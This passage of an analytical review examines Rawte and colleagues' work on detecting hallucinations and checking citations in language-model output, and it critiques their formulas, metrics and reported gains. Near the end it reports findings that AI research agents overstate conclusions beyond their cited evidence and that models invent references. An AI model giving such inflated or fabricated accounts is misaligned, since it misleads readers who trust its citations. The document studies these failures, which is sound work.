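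Researchers have continued to use entailment to detect hallucinations. *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, which the German Lamarr Institute added to its website in January 2026, uses natural language inference, another name for textual entailment, to find and quantify inconsistencies in a model's output. Other detectors mark false spans without an entailment model. *FENJI at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes one from a contest in 14 languages, which retrieved documents and prompted a language model to pick out the hallucinated characters. It did worse than baselines that marked everything, and it improved when the team removed the retrieval step. These results are not comparable with FACTOID's because they come from different data, but they suggest that irrelevant documents can make a search-based detector less accurate.

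### The automated index

The detector also allowed the group to automate its Hallucination Vulnerability Index. For HVI_auto, Rawte and colleagues gave 2,500 prompts from HILT to 15 models, ran factual entailment on the answers and counted the errors of each type. The formula is:

HVI_auto = 100 / U × Σ (δ₁H₁ + δ₂H₂ + δ₃H₃ + δ₄H₄)

U is the number of sentences. The four H terms record errors in numbers, times, people and places, and each δ is a weight that starts at one. In the first round, the score is therefore the number of detected errors per 100 sentences. This improves on the 2023 formula, in which additional serious errors could lower the score. In the second round, however, the weights again depend on the models' ranks.

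Falcon had the worst score, 80, followed by GPT-2 with 78 and Dolly with 77. GPT-4 scored 46, and T0 was best with 32. The paper concludes that larger models without RLHF are prone to hallucination, but its ranking hardly supports this. The four highest scores belong to models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, while OPT and BLOOM, with about 175 billion each, are in the middle at 53 and 52.

The index also misses any errors the detector misses. If the detector catches 71% of errors about places but only 59% of those about times, a model that mostly gets times wrong will look better than an equally inaccurate one that mostly gets places wrong.

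### Replacing doubtful words

The 2023 EMNLP paper had already proposed two ways to deal with hallucinations in finished text. One replaces the words with the highest entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty. Entropy is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one word and high when many words are about equally likely. GPT-3 was available only through a paid interface, so Rawte and colleagues used smaller open models to find the high-entropy words in its text. A second model then filled in replacements.

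They tried four models in each role. The largest drop in hallucination was 10.66, with ALBERT finding the words and DistilRoBERTa replacing them. The paper doesn't give a unit for this figure, which is the best of 16 combinations that averaged 5.8. On average, BERT was slightly better than ALBERT at finding words, and XLM-RoBERTa was better than DistilRoBERTa at replacing them, so the winning pair's result may be partly due to chance. A more basic problem is that a word to which ALBERT assigns a low probability is not necessarily one that GPT-3 generated with low confidence.

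In the paper's longer version of the Ukraine example, the original passage has Obama stating that the United States will not deploy troops to Ukraine. After the replacements, it reads "the government stated that the country would not deploy troops to unknown". This removes the false name, but also the United States and Ukraine, which were correct. The method consults no evidence, so it could have supplied Biden's name only by luck. It also leaves the worst error in place, the claim that the US was withholding financial and military assistance. The US was providing military aid, but the new version still refers to withholding support.

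Making a sentence vaguer improves its score on any measure that counts false details, because it has fewer details to get wrong. Rawte and her co-authors recommend less concrete replacements to prevent hallucination. That may be reasonable for a minor detail, but a reader who asked about American policy on Ukraine would learn little from the corrected passage.

The paper's other method sends doubtful sentences to a person instead of changing the text itself. The program searches Google for the prompt and selects the 20 sentences most similar to it from the top 20 results. An entailment model then compares each sentence of the answer with these and flags any that they refute or fail to confirm. This flagged 26% of sentences. The paper treats that as the share that needed rewriting, but a true sentence is also flagged if the search results do not cover it. This could happen often, because the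 program searches for the prompt rather than the individual claims. According to the paper, replacement works better for simple errors, such as those in numbers and abbreviations, while checking works better for more complex ones.

### Training a model to stay close to its sources

In *RADIANT*, Rawte, Roy and colleagues (2025) try to change the model itself. They address RAG, where a model may leave out or distort what the retrieved documents contain. They focus on named entities, such as people, places and organizations. Getting a name right is not enough, because the model may have changed the context. For example, Rishi Sunak could be presenting a fiscal plan to Parliament in one text and talking to artists at a festival in another.

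Entity-context divergence (ECD) measures how far an answer has moved from the retrieved text:

ECD = (1/n) Σ d(e) + (σ/n) Σ rank(missing) + (σ/n) Σ rank(added)

- n is the number of entities that appear in both texts.
- d(e) compares the words around a shared entity in the two texts. It is one minus the number of words they have in common, divided by the number of distinct words in both. It is 0 if the words are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
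- The second term penalizes entities that the answer leaves out, and the third those that it adds.
- rank(e) is the entity's rank in its text, though the paper does not explain what determines it.
- σ is the standard deviation of the ECD scores, according to the text. This is circular, since σ is needed to calculate them. A diagram instead describes it as the standard deviation of the number of shared entities.

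In the paper's worked example, the two texts share "Modi" and "India", while three items are missing and three are new. Each set of three has ranks of 2, 3 and 4, and σ is 0.5. Each penalty should therefore be 9 × 0.5 / 2 = 2.25. Adding both penalties to the context divergence of 1 gives a total of 5.5, but the paper omits the division by 2 and gets 10.

Even when calculated correctly, the penalties outweigh the part about context, which can never exceed 1, so the measure depends mostly on which names appear. It also penalizes short articles, because the retrieved text combines the most relevant 30% of sentences from 15 web pages, and a good short article would have to leave out many of the names in it. This probably explains the strange result that Gemini 1.5 Pro's highest score was 410 without any documents and 1,393 with web results. Added entities are also an imperfect sign of hallucination,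 since a model can add a true name from memory, though the paper calls them "mostly hallucinated".

To reduce ECD, the group adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Here the preferred answer is the one with the lower ECD. The training objective also includes the difference between the two ECD scores, but this may have no effect. If the answers are fixed in advance, as is usual with this method, their scores don't change as the model changes, so the difference can't guide training. Any benefit would then come from the choice of pairs.

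For Gemma-7b-it, a small Google model, the peak of the ECD scores fell by a third, from 91.0 to 60.8. Rawte and colleagues report this comparison for only one model because of limited computing power, although they also show ECD falling during the training of three others. They do not test whether the trained model's answers are more accurate by any measure other than the one it was trained on.

Staying close to retrieved documents helps only if the documents are accurate. The group also gave models retrieved text that it had made false by replacing entities. Llama 3 8B's scores peaked at 109 with this text and at 154 with the correct version, so by this measure it did better with the false text. The group warns in the paper that RADIANT could amplify biased or harmful material in retrieved documents, particularly if someone has planted it.

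## Tracing a model's statements to their sources

In her work on attribution with Nedim Lipka, Ryan Rossi and Franck Dernoncourt of Adobe Research, Rawte studies whether a cited passage supports what a model wrote, a narrower question than in her earlier papers. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a statement is attributable to a passage if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "according to this passage" in front.

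### Three approaches and the hard cases

In the abstract of a 2025 tutorial on source attribution, Rawte and colleagues divide the methods into three groups. The division comes from Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*:

- **Direct model-driven attribution.** The model supplies references from memory along with its answer, and may invent them. In an early test that the survey cites, only 14% of the references ChatGPT suggested existed.
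- **Post-retrieval answering.** This is RAG. Besides the documents, the model may still draw on things it remembers, and a reader can't easily tell which parts those are.
- **Post-generation attribution.** The model answers first. A program then searches for support, using both the question and the answer, and corrects the answer if necessary.

Post-generation attribution works with any model because it needs only the finished text, but a passage found afterwards cannot show where the model got its statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement and faithful if the model relied on the document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful. A correct citation is enough to check a fact, but not to learn how the model arrived at it. Rawte and her co-authors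 define attribution in the abstract as tracing content to the documents that informed it, which is closer to faithfulness, but their experiments test whether documents support the content.

The tutorial's "hard cases" are answers not stated in any passage, such as calculations, deductions, comparisons and opinions. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A model that says the trilogy runs for 558 minutes is right, but that number appears nowhere in the source. A checker has to add up the times, know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the cinema versions. For such cases, Rawte and her colleagues planned to look for traces of the reasoning inside the model. They also planned to cover charts, sources in other languages, and tables, where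 a useful citation points to particular rows and columns.

The tutorial was scheduled for December 2025 in Mumbai, and its abstract appeared in the conference proceedings. It was cancelled because of "unforeseen speaker unavailability", according to Underline's *IJCNLP-AACL 2025 Workshops and Tutorials Program*.

### Checking citations with a yes-or-no question

Rawte's first paper on attribution dates from her internship at Adobe Research. *Document Attribution* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) treats citation checking as textual entailment. The method gives a language model a claim and its reference and asks a yes-or-no question, whether the reference entails the claim. It is zero-shot, meaning the model is not trained on the task. In the paper's example, the claim is that De Beers owns 40% of the world's diamonds. The parts of the reference printed in the paper describe the company's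 dominant position and the sale of most of its stockpile but do not mention 40%, so on that evidence the answer should be no.

The test data came from *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark assembled from seven existing datasets. Four of these also supply training examples, so their test claims resemble the data that a model trained on the benchmark has learned from. The other three test how well such a model performs on unfamiliar data. The distinction matters less for Rawte's method, which trains on neither group.

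Rawte and colleagues report gains of 0.27% on familiar data and 2.4% on unfamiliar data over the best baseline. That baseline used the same model, Flan-UL2, with a different prompt, so the comparison is between two prompts.

The first gain is an average score of 73.8 instead of 73.6, a difference of only a few claims out of 1,610. Even this gain is doubtful, because the four scores printed for the new prompt average 74.9. The 73.8 and two of the four scores are identical to AttributionBench's figures for a much smaller model trained on the task, so they were probably left over from the earlier table.

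On unfamiliar data, the average rose from 81.3 to 83.4. (This is a gain of 2.6%; the 2.4% matches the gap to the group's own run with GPT-4o.) But the two scores measure different things. F1 combines two shares: how many of the "yes" answers are right, and how many of the supported claims get a "yes". AttributionBench calculates F1 for supported claims, does the same for unsupported ones, and averages the two, which gives macro-F1. Rawte and her co-authors' figures match F1 for supported claims alone. Their error rates make it possible to work out the macro-F1:

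| Unfamiliar dataset | Earlier prompt, macro-F1 | New prompt, as reported | New prompt, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 82.2 | 81.6 | 79.1 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 87.7 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| HAGRID | 73.9 | 80.7 | 75.2 |
| Average | 81.3 | 83.4 | 80.8 |

By the same measure, the new prompt did slightly worse than the old one. It also wrongly accepted 43% of the unsupported claims in HAGRID. Accepting an unsupported claim is worse for a reader than rejecting a supported one, because it leaves a bad citation in place.

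Li and colleagues had already found that rewording the prompt for GPT-3.5 mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. They attributed 66% of the 321 GPT-3.5 mistakes they examined to missed details. In one case, the source described a party leader who fell out of favour, and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that the leader had become a traitor. Another 27% arose because the people who labelled the data had seen the whole web page, while the model was given only an extract.

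An editor also can't tell from a bare "yes" or "no" what to fix. A newer checker, *SEVA* (2026), compares a claim with its source part by part. If the claim mentions 500 participants from 12 countries and the source mentions 500 volunteers from 8 nations, *SEVA* accepts the 500, rejects the 12 and suggests changing it to 8.

The other experiment in *Document Attribution* used a model's attention weights, which are numbers that determine how much the model draws on each word when it processes another. The group fed the weights from each of 12 layers of Flan-T5-small to a simple classifier, which classified claims as supported or unsupported by the reference. The test set had 84 claims of each kind.

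The classifiers for eight layers had F1 scores of about 66 or 67, compared with 20 when the group asked the model directly. Rawte and colleagues call the results mixed but see signs of improvement. However, a program that always answers "yes" on balanced data gets an F1 of 66.7, and these eight classifiers answered "yes" almost every time, accepting at least 98.8% of the unsupported claims. The other four answered "no" nearly every time. The best classifiers were right on 85 of 168 claims, so the experiment provides no evidence that attention helps with this task.

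Tracing statements to their sources has also proved difficult in later work on larger models. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested whether attribution scores show if a model used the supplied text or what it had learned in training. For two models with 8 billion parameters, the scores did about as well as guessing.

### DAVinCI: evidence first, then a verdict

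In *Trust but Verify*, Rawte and colleagues present DAVinCI, a framework that finds evidence for a claim and then checks the claim against it. The first stage, attribution, either keeps whole passages as evidence or uses a question-answering model to extract the most relevant words. In the second stage, verification, an entailment classifier labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.6, the program changes the label to "not enough information". When there are several passages, it combines the verdicts by majority vote or a weighted average.

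One FEVER claim is that Caroline Kennedy is American. The first stage supplies the sentence on her nationality and career, and the classifier labels the claim "supported". That label would stand at a confidence of 0.9 but change to "not enough information" at 0.55. If the first stage had extracted only "author, attorney, and diplomat", even a perfect classifier could not confirm the claim, because the evidence would not mention her nationality.

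The paper calls the cut-off "confidence calibration", but calibration usually means adjusting a model's confidence to match how often the model is right, which a fixed cut-off doesn't do. The paper also promises in its abstract to trace claims to components inside the model, but lists this as not yet done in its limitations section. The experiments didn't involve a search either, because both datasets come with evidence for each claim.

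The group tested four entailment classifiers on 2,287 claims from FEVER, which is based on Wikipedia, and 1,535 from CLIMATE-FEVER, which covers climate change. Accuracy rose from 0.36–0.42 to 0.42–0.48 on FEVER and from 0.58–0.65 to 0.60–0.66 on CLIMATE-FEVER. According to the abstract, accuracy, precision, recall and F1 improved by 5–20%. These are relative gains, and the range is approximate, since accuracy alone improved by 2–22% on FEVER and 2–5% on CLIMATE-FEVER.

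The ablations, in which the group varied one part of the system at a time, show where the gains may come from. These are average accuracies over the four classifiers, in per cent:

| Version | FEVER | CLIMATE-FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone (baseline) | 39.5 | 60.8 |
| DAVinCI with whole passages | 46.0 | 61.3 |
| DAVinCI with extracted words | 34.5 | 56.8 |
| DAVinCI with cut-off at 0.6 | 44.3 | 63.0 |
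| DAVinCI with cut-off at 0.7 | 42.5 | 64.0 |
| DAVinCI with cut-off at 0.8 | 41.3 | 64.5 |
| DAVinCI with cut-off at 0.9 | 39.3 | 64.8 |
| Always the most common label | 35.5 | 64.9 |

On CLIMATE-FEVER, "not enough information" is the right answer for 996 of the 1,535 claims. A stricter cut-off produces that answer more often, so accuracy rises slowly towards that of a program that always gives it. On FEVER, where the labels are more evenly spread, every stricter cut-off lowers accuracy. These results do not support the paper's claim that 0.7 is the best setting for both datasets, although precision did rise for some classifiers, and caution has some value where a wrong verdict is worse than none.

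The source of the FEVER gain is unclear. The baseline and the whole-passage version both give the classifier all the evidence, yet their scores differ by 6.5 points, and the paper does not explain why. The paper describes the main version as using extracted words, but those did worst in the ablation, so the main results probably come from whole passages. The baseline is also suspiciously weak. One classifier appears from its name to have been trained on FEVER, but its accuracy was 0.38, hardly better than always choosing the most common label. A fault in the set-up could explain this.

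The clearest finding is that whole passages work better than extracts, by 11.5 points on FEVER and 4.5 on CLIMATE-FEVER. This makes citations harder to design, because a short highlighted phrase is easier for a reader to check but may omit words needed to verify the claim.

### Supported is not the same as true

"Supported" describes the relation between a claim and a passage. If a web page wrongly says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, it supports the claim that the tower opened then. A true claim can also have a citation that doesn't support it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are true and leave the quality of the source to separate measures.

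In the tutorial abstract, Rawte and colleagues treat this as a practical advantage, because checking the truth of a statement directly is difficult, whereas a citation lets readers see the source and judge for themselves. That is reasonable only if readers check the source. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 Americans and found that reference links increased trust in AI answers by about the same amount whether or not the links were valid. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations increased trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though this may be because sceptical people check more often.

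In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web citations. For the leading models of the time, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. With GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% as the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

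These figures may be somewhat low, because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Estimates from other tests are higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. Either way, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for a particular claim. Checking the claim involves finding the sentence that supports it and deciding whether the source is reliable.

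Even a reliable source that supports the claim may not be enough, because other evidence can count against it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) compared the conclusions of AI-written reports with all the documents each report cited. They used one program to look for support and another to look for qualifications and counter-evidence. One report concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than diffusion, the established method. A paper it cited found that people preferred the newer model's images, but a table in that paper showed that the model scored lower than a diffusion model on an automatic test.

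In each of the seven systems tested, at least 22% of conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence, and for Gemini Deep Research the share was 85% to 93%. An entailment check can miss such overstatement if it is given only the passage that supports the conclusion. DAVinCI can accept several passages, but its majority vote could discard the one that contains an important exception.
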